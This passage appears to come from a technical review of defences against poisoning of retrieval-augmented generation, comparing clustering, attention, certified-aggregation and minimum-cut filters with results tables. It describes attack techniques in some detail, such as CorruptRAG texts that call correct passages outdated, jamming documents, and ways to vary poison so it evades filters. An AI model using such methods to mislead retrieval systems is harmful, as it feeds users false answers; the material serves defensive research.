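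If the threshold for a question exceeds 0.702, the method forms no clusters and keeps every passage. This cap is 80% of the average distance between clean passages retrieved for 300 sample questions. A defender therefore needs some clean documents to set the cap, but not to run the filter.

### The filters on ten passages

Suppose a user asks who designed a town's bridge, and the system retrieves ten passages. Five are poisoned and name the same false designer, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to one another. The five clean passages have a similarity of 0.60 to one another and 0.55 to each poisoned passage.

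TrustRAG's first stage puts the five poisoned passages in one cluster and removes it, provided they also share enough wording. RAGDefender finds two clusters of five, so it estimates that five passages are poisoned whichever cluster it treats as poisoned. Five passages form ten pairs, and the ten most similar pairs are all between poisoned passages. Each poisoned passage appears in four of these pairs and scores 4 × 0.95² = 3.61, and each clean passage scores zero. GuardRAG finds nearest-neighbour distances of 0.32 for the poisoned passages and 0.89 for the clean ones, sets its threshold at 0.61, and removes the only cluster that forms.

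Now suppose only one of the ten passages is poisoned. It still has a similarity of 0.55 to each of the nine clean ones. The clean passages have a similarity of 0.60 to one another, except for two articles about the designer, which have a similarity of 0.80 to each other.

TrustRAG's first stage finds no cluster above 0.85 and removes nothing. GuardRAG computes a threshold of 0.76, which is above its cap, and also removes nothing.

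RAGDefender does worse, even though its clustering correctly separates the poisoned passage from the nine clean ones. If half of the passages or fewer contain the distinctive words, it estimates that one passage is poisoned. It then takes the most similar pair, which is the two articles about the designer, and removes one of them. If most of the passages contain the distinctive words, as they might when all of them discuss the same bridge, it estimates that nine are poisoned. Because nine passages can form 36 pairs, it takes the 36 most similar pairs. These are all pairs of clean passages, so RAGDefender removes all nine and gives the generator only the poisoned one.

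| Filter | Five poisoned and five clean | One poisoned and nine clean |
|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, first stage | Removes the five poisoned passages | Removes nothing |
| RAGDefender | Removes the five poisoned passages | Removes one clean passage, or all nine |
| GuardRAG | Removes the five poisoned passages | Removes nothing |

The outcome depends on the similarities chosen. A false passage that closely imitates the correct one would belong to the most similar pair, and RAGDefender might remove it. But the example shows that RAGDefender's clustering rule always removes at least one passage, even if all of them are clean. This seems to do little harm when there is no attack. RAGDefender still kept the passage containing the answer for 97% of the questions in Natural Questions, and accuracy fell by 2% with one generator and not measurably with the others.

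### Results against groups of poisoned passages

Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG against PoisonedRAG with different numbers of poisoned documents. The table gives their results for Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and five retrieved passages.

| Poisoned documents inserted | Attack success, no defence | First stage only | Both stages | Correct answers, no defence | First stage only | Both stages |
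|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 71% | 65% | 82% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% | 26% | 43% | 82% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% | 4% | 62% | 83% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% | 3% | 56% | 84% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% | 2% | 51% | 85% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 67% | 83% |

Clustering alone stops most attacks that use two or more documents. More surprisingly, the full system's accuracy hardly changes between zero and five poisoned documents. Much of this stability probably comes from the generator's own knowledge, since Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% of these questions correctly without retrieval. Prompting it to write out relevant knowledge first may raise that figure.

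RAGDefender also did well when its assumptions held. With GPT-4o as the generator and four poisoned passages for every clean one, it reduced attack success on Natural Questions to 3% for each of three attacks, and 73% to 75% of answers were correct. It was less reliable in BlendedRAG, a pipeline that combines embedding search with keyword matching, where attack success on MS-MARCO fell only from 87% to 78%.

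RAGDefender may achieve its low attack rates partly by removing a lot of text. In the four-to-one test, each question had 20 poisoned and five clean passages. RAGDefender estimated 21.4 poisoned passages on average and detected 94% of the poisoned ones. If it removed as many passages as it estimated, it took out about 19 poisoned and two or three clean ones, leaving about one poisoned and two or three clean. In that case, much of the remaining protection came from the generator using the clean passages over the poisoned one.

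GuardRAG's tests also assumed a substantial amount of poison. When GuardRAG was tested against five fluent PoisonedRAG texts per question, attacks succeeded on an average of 4% of HotpotQA questions, 1% of Natural Questions and 8% of MS-MARCO questions across six generators. Retrieving more passages improved accuracy in particular. In a test with three poisoned passages, 60% of answers were correct after filtering a set of five and 86% after filtering a set of ten.

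### Making the poison less alike

An attacker who knows about these filters can vary the poisoned texts. When the attacker minimised the similarity between passages, RAGDefender still reduced attack success on MS-MARCO from 97% to 15%. Attack success was 12% when the attacker replaced words with synonyms and 8% when the attacker paraphrased the passages. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* also tested groups of passages that each supported a different false answer. With ten poisoned passages for every clean one, attack success was 18%, compared with 99% without a defence.

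TrustRAG was similarly robust when Zhou and colleagues varied the style and reasoning of the poisoned documents. Attack success with the Mistral Nemo generator was between 1% and 9%. These results cover both stages together, so they don't show how well the clustering worked on its own.

The attack on GuardRAG required more of the attacker, who wrote 15 candidate texts, observed how the defence responded, and searched for the five that best avoided forming a cluster while still reaching the top ten. The attack success rate was 23%, compared with 6% when the attacker only wrote two different groups of texts. The share of retrieved poison that GuardRAG removed fell from 99% to 72%.

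Making five passages support the same answer without making them similar seems difficult, but these attackers all kept roughly to the usual PoisonedRAG form. An attacker who can insert more passages could also split them into two well-separated groups of three or more. GuardRAG removes only one cluster per question, so at least one group would remain in the context.

### Agreement among genuine documents

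Similarity can't show whether several passages agree because an attacker wrote them or because they are all correct. *GuardRAG* gives the example of a question about which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania. Five poisoned passages gave Montgomery County and four clean ones gave Lehigh County, which is correct. The method put all nine in one cluster and removed them, leaving only an apartment listing. The generator still answered correctly, but from its own knowledge, with no supporting passage left.

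GuardRAG can also remove clean passages when there is no attack. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages to the retrieved set, it removed 36% of the clean passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Exact copies did not cause this problem because the duplicate filter had already reduced them to one. Several versions of a company policy could resemble the paraphrases.

An attacker could exploit this by inserting several paraphrases of a true document. The filter might then remove the original along with the paraphrases. The attacker would not control the answer but could deprive the system of its best evidence, and a fact-checker would find no false claims in the inserted texts.

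### When the filter leaves nothing

RAGDefender needs at least one clean passage in the retrieved set, and an ordinary top-five search under PoisonedRAG often returns none. In a test of the released TrustRAG and RAGDefender code on PoisonedRAG's released texts, the retriever's top five held 4.79 poisoned passages per question on average, or 479 out of 500 over 100 questions. The 21 clean passages were spread over at most 21 questions, so for at least 79 questions all five passages were poisoned.

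RAGDefender cannot handle questions for which all five retrieved passages are poisoned. Its clustering rule always produces two groups and flags only one, so it estimates that at most four of the five are poisoned. Its rule for questions that need several passages cannot flag all five either, because they cannot all be above their own average. At least one poisoned passage therefore always remains. In the bridge example, if the retriever returned only the five texts that name the false designer, the generator would still read one of them even if RAGDefender removed the other four.

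TrustRAG removed every retrieved passage for 84 of the 100 questions. A perfect filter would have done so for at least 79, so removing them all was mostly correct. Whether this counts as protection depends on what the system does when it has no passages.

An empty context is enough if the only aim is to keep the generator from repeating the attacker's claim, although the generator may make the same mistake on its own. But the system was supposed to answer from documents, and the attacker has made them unavailable. In a search engine for medical guidelines, an answer the generator gives without documents may be nearly as bad as a poisoned one.

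The harm from an empty context depends on how much the generator already knows. If it could answer 70% of the 84 questions unaided, as Llama 3.1 8B did on Natural Questions, it would get about 59 right. The workshop version of TrustRAG includes a much harder dataset, RAMDocs, whose documents contain ambiguity, errors and noise. A system without retrieval answered only 5.8% of RAMDocs questions correctly, a rate that would give about five correct answers out of 84. Questions about a company's internal documents are probably closer to the second case, since a public model was not trained on those documents.

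Some of TrustRAG's published accuracy may also come from empty contexts. With five poisoned documents, the first stage alone gave 67% correct answers on Natural Questions and 77% on MS-MARCO, while the same generator without retrieval scored 70% and 75%. The scores would be about this close if the filter often removed every passage. On HotpotQA, however, the first stage scored 54% and the generator without retrieval scored 38%, so either some useful passages survived or the prompts differed in a way that helped.

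A better response to an empty context is to retrieve more passages. With five poisoned texts per question, the sixth-ranked passage is usually clean. GuardRAG in effect does this by starting with ten passages. An attacker can respond by inserting more texts, but each one adds to the repetition that the filter checks for. If deeper retrieval also finds nothing, the system can report to the user that it has no reliable documents. Evaluations should count this outcome separately from both correct answers and successful attacks.

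### Attacks that use one document

An attack that uses a single document evades filters that look for repetition among retrieved passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CorruptRAG, which inserts one text per question. The text starts with the target question so that it will be retrieved. To override the correct passages that remain in the context, it then states that many sources give an outdated answer and that the latest information confirms the attacker's answer. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text to sound more natural. *DenialRAG* also studies attacks that need only one document.

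The workshop version of TrustRAG shows that clustering is poor at detecting a lone poisoned document. The F1 score, which combines the share of poison caught with the share of flagged passages that are poisoned, fell from 84.9 with two poisoned documents to 3.1 with one, and the filter still discarded about 14% of the clean passages. Removing the word-overlap check raised F1 to 35.8 but increased the share of clean passages discarded to 45%. Zhou and colleagues intend this first stage to let lone poisoned documents through and rely on the second stage to deal with them.

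The next table shows how well this worked with one PoisonedRAG document and three generators. The third column gives the share of questions the generator answered correctly without retrieval.

| Dataset | Generator | Correct without retrieval | Attack success, no defence | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 81% | 47% | 18% |
| | Mistral Nemo 12B | 57% | 68% | 54% | 13% |
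| | GPT-4o | 64% | 48% | 46% | 6% |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| | Mistral Nemo 12B | 70% | 51% | 40% | 11% |
| | GPT-4o | 76% | 39% | 35% | 4% |

The first stage hardly helped with GPT-4o. Using both stages always helped, but the remaining attack success on HotpotQA was three times as high with Llama as with GPT-4o. On that dataset, the generators that could answer more questions from their own knowledge were also harder to mislead. This is consistent with the second stage depending on that knowledge, but three models are too few to separate its effect from that of general reasoning ability.

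These results probably overstate the protection against CorruptRAG. An ordinary PoisonedRAG text asserts a false answer without giving a reason to doubt the correct one, whereas a CorruptRAG text presents the correct answer as outdated. The generator cannot rule this out for facts that might have changed since its training, such as who runs a company. If it relies on its training knowledge anyway, it will also reject genuine updates.

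How effective a filter appears also depends on how attack success is measured. In Dahal and Xiong's test with one poisoned passage, TrustRAG seemed useless when they counted answers that contained the attacker's string, but effective when they counted answers that endorsed the attacker's claim.

An attacker can also use a single "blocker" document to make the generator refuse to answer, which is called a jamming attack. On Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, this worked on 20% to 23% of questions without a defence and on 2% or fewer with TrustRAG. TrustRAG's second stage is well suited to countering this attack because a generator that already has an answer from its own knowledge is less likely to refuse. It would help less with questions the generator cannot answer from its own knowledge.

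The evidence for RAGDefender is thinner. On HotpotQA with the Vicuna 7B generator, attacks using a single poisoned passage succeeded 20% of the time, the same rate as in the standard test with equal numbers of poisoned and clean passages. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* takes this as a sign that the filter works against minimal poisoning, but doesn't report the single-passage attack's success rate without the filter. For HotpotQA, RAGDefender also uses the estimate based on mean and median similarity rather than the clustering rule, so the result doesn't address the bridge example, where the clustering rule removed clean passages and kept the poison.

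### Reading the generator's attention

If only one retrieved passage is poisoned, there is no other poison for it to resemble, but it still has to change the answer for the attack to work. *Through the Stealth Lens* looks for this influence in the generator's attention weights. If one passage out of five determines the answer, the generator will probably attend to it much more than to the others.

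The filter adds up the attention from the words of the answer to each passage and converts the totals to shares. If the variance of the shares is above a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the largest share and repeats the calculation. The defence requires a limited set of benign passages to set this threshold, because they show how unevenly attention is distributed when there is no attack.

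Suppose the threshold is 30, with shares in percentage points.

| Retrieved passages | Attention shares | Variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five clean, all useful | 26, 22, 20, 18, 14 | 16 | Keeps all five |
| One poisoned, four clean | 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 400 | Removes the poisoned passage |
| Five poisoned | 22, 21, 20, 19, 18 | 2 | Keeps all five |
| Five clean, one useful | 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 400 | Removes the useful passage |

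The third row shows why the method assumes that fewer than half of the passages are poisoned. When every retrieved passage supports the same false answer, none necessarily stands out. The filter therefore complements clustering, which works best when several passages are poisoned.

The last row is a more awkward case because it involves no attacker. If only one clean passage contains the answer, a good generator should concentrate on it. The filter therefore works best on questions that several passages can answer, and the benign passages used to set the threshold need to cover the kinds of questions users will ask. With a threshold set on well-covered subjects, the filter could remove the only useful source on an obscure one.

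In experiments, the attention filter improved accuracy by up to about 20% over earlier defences. The researchers also designed attacks that tried to change the answer without attracting unusual attention, and these succeeded up to 35% of the time. Avoiding detection therefore makes an attacker less successful, but they can still change many answers. These attacks required optimisation, so the result is little evidence of whether a persuasive passage written by hand could do the same.

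If the generator is closed, the defender has to use an open substitute's attention instead. The substitute may respond differently to poisoned passages. In TrustRAG's tests, a single PoisonedRAG document misled an undefended Llama 3.1 8B on 81% of HotpotQA questions and GPT-4o on only 48%. The defender also has to generate one answer before filtering and another afterwards.

Sparse document attention (2026) changes the generator's attention instead of measuring it. A language model normally processes each retrieved passage in light of the earlier ones. Sparse document attention blocks these connections, so the generator processes each passage separately and combines them only when it answers. This could weaken a text like CorruptRAG's, which tries to discredit the passages around it, although the generator still reads the claim when it writes the answer. The method needs no threshold or clean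 passages, and it avoids deleting useful passages that happen to attract attention. But the defender must be able to change the attention mask, which controls which words the model can connect, and hosted generators don't usually allow that. If every retrieved passage is poisoned, the generator still gets the same false answer from each one.

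## Certified aggregation and the limit on poisoned passages

A filter protects the generator only if it detects the poisoned text, and an attacker can keep rewriting that text until the filter misses it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence that limits how much each retrieved passage can affect the answer, without trying to find the poisoned ones. For some questions, this makes it possible to prove that the answer will stay correct whatever the attacker writes, as long as the attacker controls no more than a fixed number of the retrieved passages.

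The attacker in this threat model may know the algorithm and its settings, the generator's weights, the corpus and the user's question. The attacker's passages may contain any text, including instructions to the generator, and may appear at any rank. The only restriction is on k′, the number of retrieved passages the attacker controls. Most of the experiments use k′ = 1 with ten retrieved passages.

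RobustRAG operates after retrieval, so the defender does not need the retriever's weights or a clean corpus. One version uses only the generator's output text, so it also works with a hosted model. Another needs the generator's next-token probabilities.

Xiang and colleagues argue that some limit on k′ is unavoidable. If poisoned passages outnumber the useful ones, even a person could not work out the right answer from the passages alone. Several later papers similarly assume an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned. RobustRAG's condition is stricter because irrelevant clean passages do not count towards the majority.

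### Answering from each passage separately

The keyword version of RobustRAG takes the following steps:

1. It divides the retrieved passages into groups of neighbours in the ranking. The default group size is one.
2. The generator answers the question from each group alone, or replies "I don't know".
3. It extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
4. It discards keywords whose count is below a threshold.
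5. The generator answers the question again, using the remaining keywords and no passages.

In an ordinary RAG prompt, one passage can discredit the others, as CorruptRAG's text does by calling them outdated. In RobustRAG, a poisoned passage can change only its own group's answer. Repeating a false name doesn't help the attacker either, because each answer adds at most one to a keyword's count.

Keywords lose too much information when the answer is a paragraph, so the decoding version combines the groups' predictions one token at a time. It adds up the probabilities the groups assign to each possible next token and picks the token with the highest total. A probability cannot exceed 1, so each poisoned passage can add at most 1 to a token's total. For long answers, if the two highest totals are too close, RobustRAG uses the token the generator would choose without any passages. The attacker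 may be able to trigger this fallback but cannot choose the token it produces.

### A simplified certificate

The proof is simplest for a multiple-choice question on which each passage casts one vote. Suppose 7 of 10 passages lead the generator to the right answer and the other 3 lead to "I don't know". In the worst case, each poisoned passage displaces a useful one and votes for the same wrong answer. With u useful passages and k′ poisoned ones, the right answer wins if

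u − k′ > k′, that is, if k′ < u/2

| Useful passages before the attack | Poisoned passages tolerated | Vote at that limit | Vote with one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 4 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |

Clean passages with wrong answers reduce the margin. If two of the three remaining passages in the first row gave the same outdated answer, an attacker who added two votes to it would lose 5 to 4, but a third added vote would win.

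The worst case is too pessimistic for an attacker who can only insert passages, because inserted passages push out the lowest-ranked ones. If the seven useful passages rank highest, the first three insertions displace only useless passages, and a fourth still leaves the right answer ahead by 6 to 4. An attacker who can edit existing documents is more dangerous because they can choose which passages to replace.

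### The certificate for keywords

Simple voting doesn't work for open questions because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. The keyword certificate instead requires the generator to answer correctly from every set of keywords that an attacker could cause to reach the final step.

For short answers, the default threshold is the smaller of 3 and 20% of the number of answers other than "I don't know". Suppose a user asks for the highest mountain and the system retrieves ten passages. Six clean passages produce answers containing "Everest", and one of those answers also mentions Nepal. Three passages produce "I don't know", and the tenth, which is poisoned, produces an answer naming Mount Fuji. Seven answers count, so the threshold is 1.4.

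| Keyword | Count from clean passages | Highest count the attacker can reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | 6 | 7 | Always kept |
| Nepal | 1 | 2 | Kept if the attacker also mentions it |
| Fuji | 0 | 1 | Always discarded |

The generator can therefore receive either "Everest" alone or "Everest" and "Nepal". If it answers correctly in both cases, no text in the poisoned passage can change the result. The number of possible sets doubles with each additional keyword of the middle kind. Xiang and colleagues treat a question as uncertified if there are more than 15 such keywords.

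With the default settings, this certificate is harder to satisfy than the vote. If only three passages are useful and one poisoned passage replaces one of them, the vote is still 2 to 1. But with only three answers, the keyword threshold drops to 0.6, so "Fuji" passes. The generator may still choose Everest, but the certificate no longer guarantees it. The threshold exceeds 1 only when at least six passages produce an answer. With ten passages it never exceeds 2, so two poisoned passages can always introduce a new word.

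A defender can tolerate more poison by raising the threshold. With seven answers, a threshold of half the answers is 3.5, which keeps a word supported by four answers and discards one supported by three, as the vote does. But a higher threshold also removes correct details found in only a few passages.

Computing a certificate requires the clean search results and the correct answer, which researchers have for a test set but an operator lacks for a live question. Certified accuracy therefore measures how often the guarantee holds on the test questions, and the operator can't tell which live answers the guarantee covers.

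### Certified and measured accuracy

Xiang and colleagues used Google Search to retrieve ten passages for each of 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, and 100 from Natural Questions. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. The table gives the RealtimeQA results for the keyword version when one passage is poisoned in the style of PoisonedRAG, with its false text repeated ten times.

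| Generator | Correct without attack, no defence | Correct without attack, RobustRAG | Correct under attack, no defence | Correct under attack, RobustRAG | Certified correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 71% | 16% | 72% | 38% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61% | 64% | 9% | 64% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 56% | 52% | 52% | 38% |

On Natural Questions, certified accuracy ranged from 26% to 37% for the keyword version, and from 29% to 36% for the decoding version on the two open models. The decoding version was impractical for GPT-3.5 because each request to the hosted model could return probabilities for only one token.

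The measured accuracy is much higher than the certified accuracy because it reflects only the attack tested, while the certificate must hold for every possible malicious text. With Mistral, the strongest possible attack on one passage would leave between 38% and 72% of the RealtimeQA answers correct. With GPT-3.5, RobustRAG reduced the share of answers containing the attacker's claim from 32% to 5%, but it produced no more correct answers than the undefended system.

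Certified accuracy was much higher, at 69% to 71%, on a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, where RobustRAG could use the simple vote. With Mistral, it was still above 50% when three of the ten passages were poisoned. For open questions, it fell to zero when five were poisoned.

Editing an existing passage was more harmful than inserting one. With Mistral, certified accuracy fell from 38% to 28% for the keyword version on RealtimeQA and from 29% to 13% for the decoding version on Natural Questions.

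When each of ten passages forms its own group, the keyword version of RobustRAG needs eleven generator calls instead of one. The first ten are short and can run in parallel, so the delay grows proportionally less than the number of calls. In tests with Mistral, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as the undefended system, depending on the version and the task.

### A limit on retrieved passages, not on the corpus

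The proof concerns the passages that reach the generator and does not limit how many documents an attacker can add to the corpus. One attacker can add enough to fill the top-k. PoisonedRAG adds five texts per question, and nearly all of them reach the top five. If ten passages were retrieved, these texts would make up half of them, and certified accuracy on open questions reached zero at that proportion.

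Xiang and colleagues justify assuming a small k′ for web search by arguing that an attacker would have to get several websites into a search engine's top results. RobustRAG does not enforce this limit, but an operator could by allowing only one passage per website or per author in the top-k. The limit on poisoned passages would then become a limit on how many websites or accounts the attacker controls.

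Retrieving more passages also dilutes a fixed number of poisoned ones. In RobustRAG's tests, certified accuracy rose with the number of passages, but the gains were smaller beyond ten because lower-ranked passages contain less relevant information.

A search index tuned for speed can increase the poisoned share of the retrieved evidence, because it examines only part of the corpus and may miss relevant clean passages. *TriShieldRAG* found that at the fastest setting, the index returned only 72% of the passages that an exhaustive search would have found. If one passage in five is poisoned and the index still retrieves it, its share of the evidence rises from 20% to about 26%.

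### Must every passage be sufficient alone?

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) argues that certified aggregation relies on impractical assumptions: that each useful passage is enough to answer the question on its own, that the retriever finds enough such passages, and that the system can support a generator call for each one.

Requiring each passage to answer the question on its own is a serious problem when the question combines several facts. Suppose a user asks where the designer of a bridge was born. If one passage names the designer and another gives her birthplace, the generator can't answer from either alone. RobustRAG can put both passages in the same group, but only if they are next to each other in the ranking.

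Larger groups also give the attacker more influence. Ten passages in groups of three make only four groups, so one poisoned passage can spoil a quarter of them and two can spoil half. On RealtimeQA, using groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss of accuracy in the decoding version but reduced its certified accuracy.

Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that need a single fact, and they suggest breaking complex questions into simpler ones. *RAGSentinel* later tested RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several passages. The table averages the results for Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with one PoisonedRAG text among ten passages. An attack counted as successful if the generator gave the attacker's answer.

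| Dataset | Correct without attack, no defence | Correct without attack, RobustRAG | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 73% | 65% | 39% | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 73% | 56% | 57% | 29% |
| MS-MARCO | 82% | 81% | 33% | 7% |

RobustRAG lost the most accuracy on HotpotQA and also gave the weakest protection there, as would be expected if a single passage often isn't enough to answer the question. On MS-MARCO, where one web passage is often enough, it lost almost no accuracy.

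Three useful passages are enough for a vote to withstand one poisoned passage, so Pathmanathan and colleagues overstate the requirement when they say that the retriever must find an "overwhelming number" of them. But many questions in the standard test sets have only one or two relevant passages, and no vote can protect those. Google Search probably made RobustRAG's original tests easier, because many websites repeat the same news. A shortage of relevant passages affects any defence that relies only on the retrieved passages, so it is not a reason to prefer another method of combining them.

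How much the extra generator calls matter depends on the setup. *RAGSentinel* measured 2.4 to 3.6 seconds per question for RobustRAG and about 0.5 seconds for the undefended system, a larger slowdown than in the original tests. A hosted service that charges by the token would not charge ten times as much for ten calls, because each call contains only one passage, but it would charge for the instructions and any examples in every call.

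### Fewer generator calls with weaker guarantees

Two methods from 2026 filter or combine the passages before calling the generator once. PRA-RAG (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) works with the passages' embeddings, while RAGSentinel works with the hidden states of a separate open model. Both come with theorems, but neither theorem guarantees a correct answer.

PRA-RAG forms every subset of n passages from the K retrieved and represents each subset by joining its passages' embeddings. It then looks for the subset closest to most of the others, using the smallest ball that contains more than half of them. Finally, it averages the embeddings of that subset's passages, giving more weight to those most similar to the question.

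This requires a majority of clean subsets, not just a majority of clean passages. If ε of the K passages are poisoned, the condition is

C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. A single poisoned passage contaminates every subset that includes it, so larger subsets tolerate less poison.

| Passages per subset, with K = 10 | Number of subsets | Clean subsets with 1 poisoned passage | Clean subsets with 2 | Clean subsets with 3 | Poisoned passages tolerated |
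|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 36 | 28 | 21 | 2 |
| 3 | 120 | 84 | 56 | 35 | 1 |
| 4 | 210 | 126 | 70 | 35 | 1 |

Tan and colleagues report that PRA-RAG reduced attack success on MS-MARCO to 1% and answered 71% of questions correctly when 20% of the retrieved passages were poisoned. If ten passages are retrieved, that means two are poisoned, which meets the condition for subsets of two but not for subsets of three.

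The theorem limits how far the poison can move the combined embedding. The practical version of the bound is three times the ball's estimated radius, measured as an angle. Two vectors cannot be more than 180° apart, so the bound is informative only if the radius is below 60°. A false claim can also barely move the embedding. *TriShieldRAG* cites an experiment in which changing a single figure in a document left its embedding almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.999. The threat model in *PRA-RAG* does not require clean and poisoned passages to be strictly separable, but the paper's later argument that the ball centres on clean subsets relies on strict separability.

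RAGSentinel takes the following steps:

1. An open model reads the question alone, and then again with each passage in turn.
2. For each passage, the defence measures how the passage changed the model's hidden state, and subtracts the average change.
3. It finds the centre of the results with a geometric median, which a minority of outliers cannot move far.
4. It keeps at most half of the passages, choosing those closest to the consensus, and the generator answers from them.

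The theorem states that the remaining passages will all be clean if fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned and the poisoned ones are far enough from the clean ones in this space. The second condition is demanding. If one of ten passages is poisoned, subtracting the average puts the centre of the nine clean passages only one ninth as far from zero as the poisoned passage. The theorem also requires the largest distance between two clean passages to be less than 80% of the distance from zero to that centre, which is about 9% of the poisoned passage's distance from zero. Real passages on a subject probably vary more than this, so the experiments are better evidence for RAGSentinel than the theorem is.

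In the same tests as RobustRAG, RAGSentinel reduced average attack success to 4% on Natural Questions, 9% on HotpotQA and 6% on MS-MARCO. Without an attack, it also lost less accuracy than RobustRAG on HotpotQA, answering 66% of questions correctly. But under attack on MS-MARCO, RobustRAG answered 80% correctly, compared with 74% for RAGSentinel. RAGSentinel discards at least half of the passages even when all are clean, which may remove useful evidence.

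The protection weakened before half of the passages were poisoned. With Mistral, attack success stayed below 14% when up to two of the ten passages were poisoned. When four or more were poisoned, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

### Choosing passages with a minimum cut

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, presented a defence at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that does not need to know how many passages are poisoned. The generator writes a short answer from each passage, and a second model estimates whether each pair of answers agree or conflict. RADAR then splits the passages into a set to keep and a set to discard, with the lowest total penalty:

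Σ Sᵢ over discarded passages + Σ Fᵢ over kept passages + Σ Mᵢⱼ over pairs that it splits

Sᵢ is high for a passage that ranks well and agrees with the consensus, and Fᵢ is high for one that contradicts it. Mᵢⱼ measures how strongly two answers agree, and a high value makes the method less likely to separate them. This is a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly.

An exact solution can still be wrong. Suppose a retrieved set has three clean passages and two poisoned ones, and each group agrees completely within itself but contradicts the other. The consensus formula gives all the weight to the larger group, so keeping the three clean passages has a penalty of zero. If three passages are poisoned and two are clean, keeping the poisoned ones has a penalty of zero instead. RADAR therefore still depends on a clean majority in this example. It also needs a generator call for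 every retrieved passage.

For questions asked repeatedly, RADAR can relax this requirement by remembering its previous answer. It adds that answer to the graph and updates its belief in it as

belief = πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L))

where π is the earlier support for the answer and L is its average support from the new passages. If π was 0.9 and an attack reduces L to 0.2, the belief is still 0.69. The previous answer may therefore survive a search in which most of the results are poisoned.

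The same formula would slow the response to a real change, such as the appointment of a new chief executive. It would also help preserve a false answer if the first search was already poisoned. Chen and colleagues designed the update to balance these risks, and report better robustness than existing defences on both fixed and changing search results.

### A boundary at 21% instead of 50%

An honest-majority calculation can give the wrong limit on poisoned passages even when the passage count is correct. The defence in *TriShieldRAG* scores each passage partly by how many words it shares with the other retrieved passages. The researchers expected clean passages to score higher as long as they made up more than half of the set. When they varied the share of poison, the scores of clean and poisoned passages crossed at 21% poison on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO.

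Poisoned texts for the same question tend to resemble one another, so a minority of them can contribute most of the shared vocabulary. In MS-MARCO, however, the clean passages also resemble one another because they are short web extracts with a lot of standard wording.

The researchers tried to predict the boundary from the average word overlap within each group. Their formula predicted a boundary below 21% on MS-MARCO, but they measured 56% and rejected the formula. An operator who uses this kind of score would have to measure the boundary on their own corpus. The 21% figure does not apply to RobustRAG, which counts words from separate answers rather than comparing the passages' wording.

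TriShieldRAG also asks three language models from different companies to answer and accepts an answer if two of them agree. The next table shows how often the full system gave the attacker's answer on 100 Natural Questions targets. The poisoned texts omitted the target question, which let them past the system's first filter.

| Poisoned passages out of 5 | Attack success | Average agreement among the models |
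|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

These results are probably optimistic. The system gave the inserted documents a lower trust score because the experiment labelled them as poisoned, but a real attacker would not supply such a label.

With only two of five passages poisoned, the attack still succeeded on 42% of questions. All three models read the same passages, so the same poison can mislead all of them, and they agreed most often when every passage was poisoned. *TriShieldRAG* attributes the failure to this shared context and prefers to base a vote on RobustRAG's method, which answers from each passage separately. That vote would favour the truth 3 to 2 if two passages were poisoned and the other three were useful, but all five votes would go to the false answer if every passage were poisoned.

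## An audit of how poisoning defences are tested

A detector can do well on a test without recognising false content. If every poisoned document in the test begins with the target question and no clean document does, a text search for the question will find every poisoned document. A more complicated filter may succeed for the same reason. Kumar and Sahaym examined how common this problem is in published evaluations, and how well several filters work without the feature that gives the poison away.

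### Two cues in the test poison

Kumar and Sahaym measure two properties of a test set that can be calculated from its text without running a defence. Containment is the share of poisoned documents that include the target question word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Length overlap is the share of poisoned documents whose word count falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles for clean documents. High containment or low overlap gives a detector an easy cue.

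| Corpus | Containment | Length overlap | Median length of poison | Clean 95th percentile length ÷ 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (Natural Questions) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 37 words | 24.4 |
| Medical | 1.00 | 0.00 | 42 words | 2.6 |
| Financial | 1.00 | 0.91 | 46 words | 5.6 |
| Legal | 1.00 | 0.00 | 85 words | 1.0 |

The legal overlap is zero because the clean contracts come in chunks of exactly 150 words, so almost any other length stands out.

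Containment is 1.00 throughout because the test poison follows PoisonedRAG, whose code puts the target question in front of every text it inserts. The texts released with PoisonedRAG do not include the question. Two research groups using the released texts can therefore test quite different poison, depending on whether they also run the insertion code.

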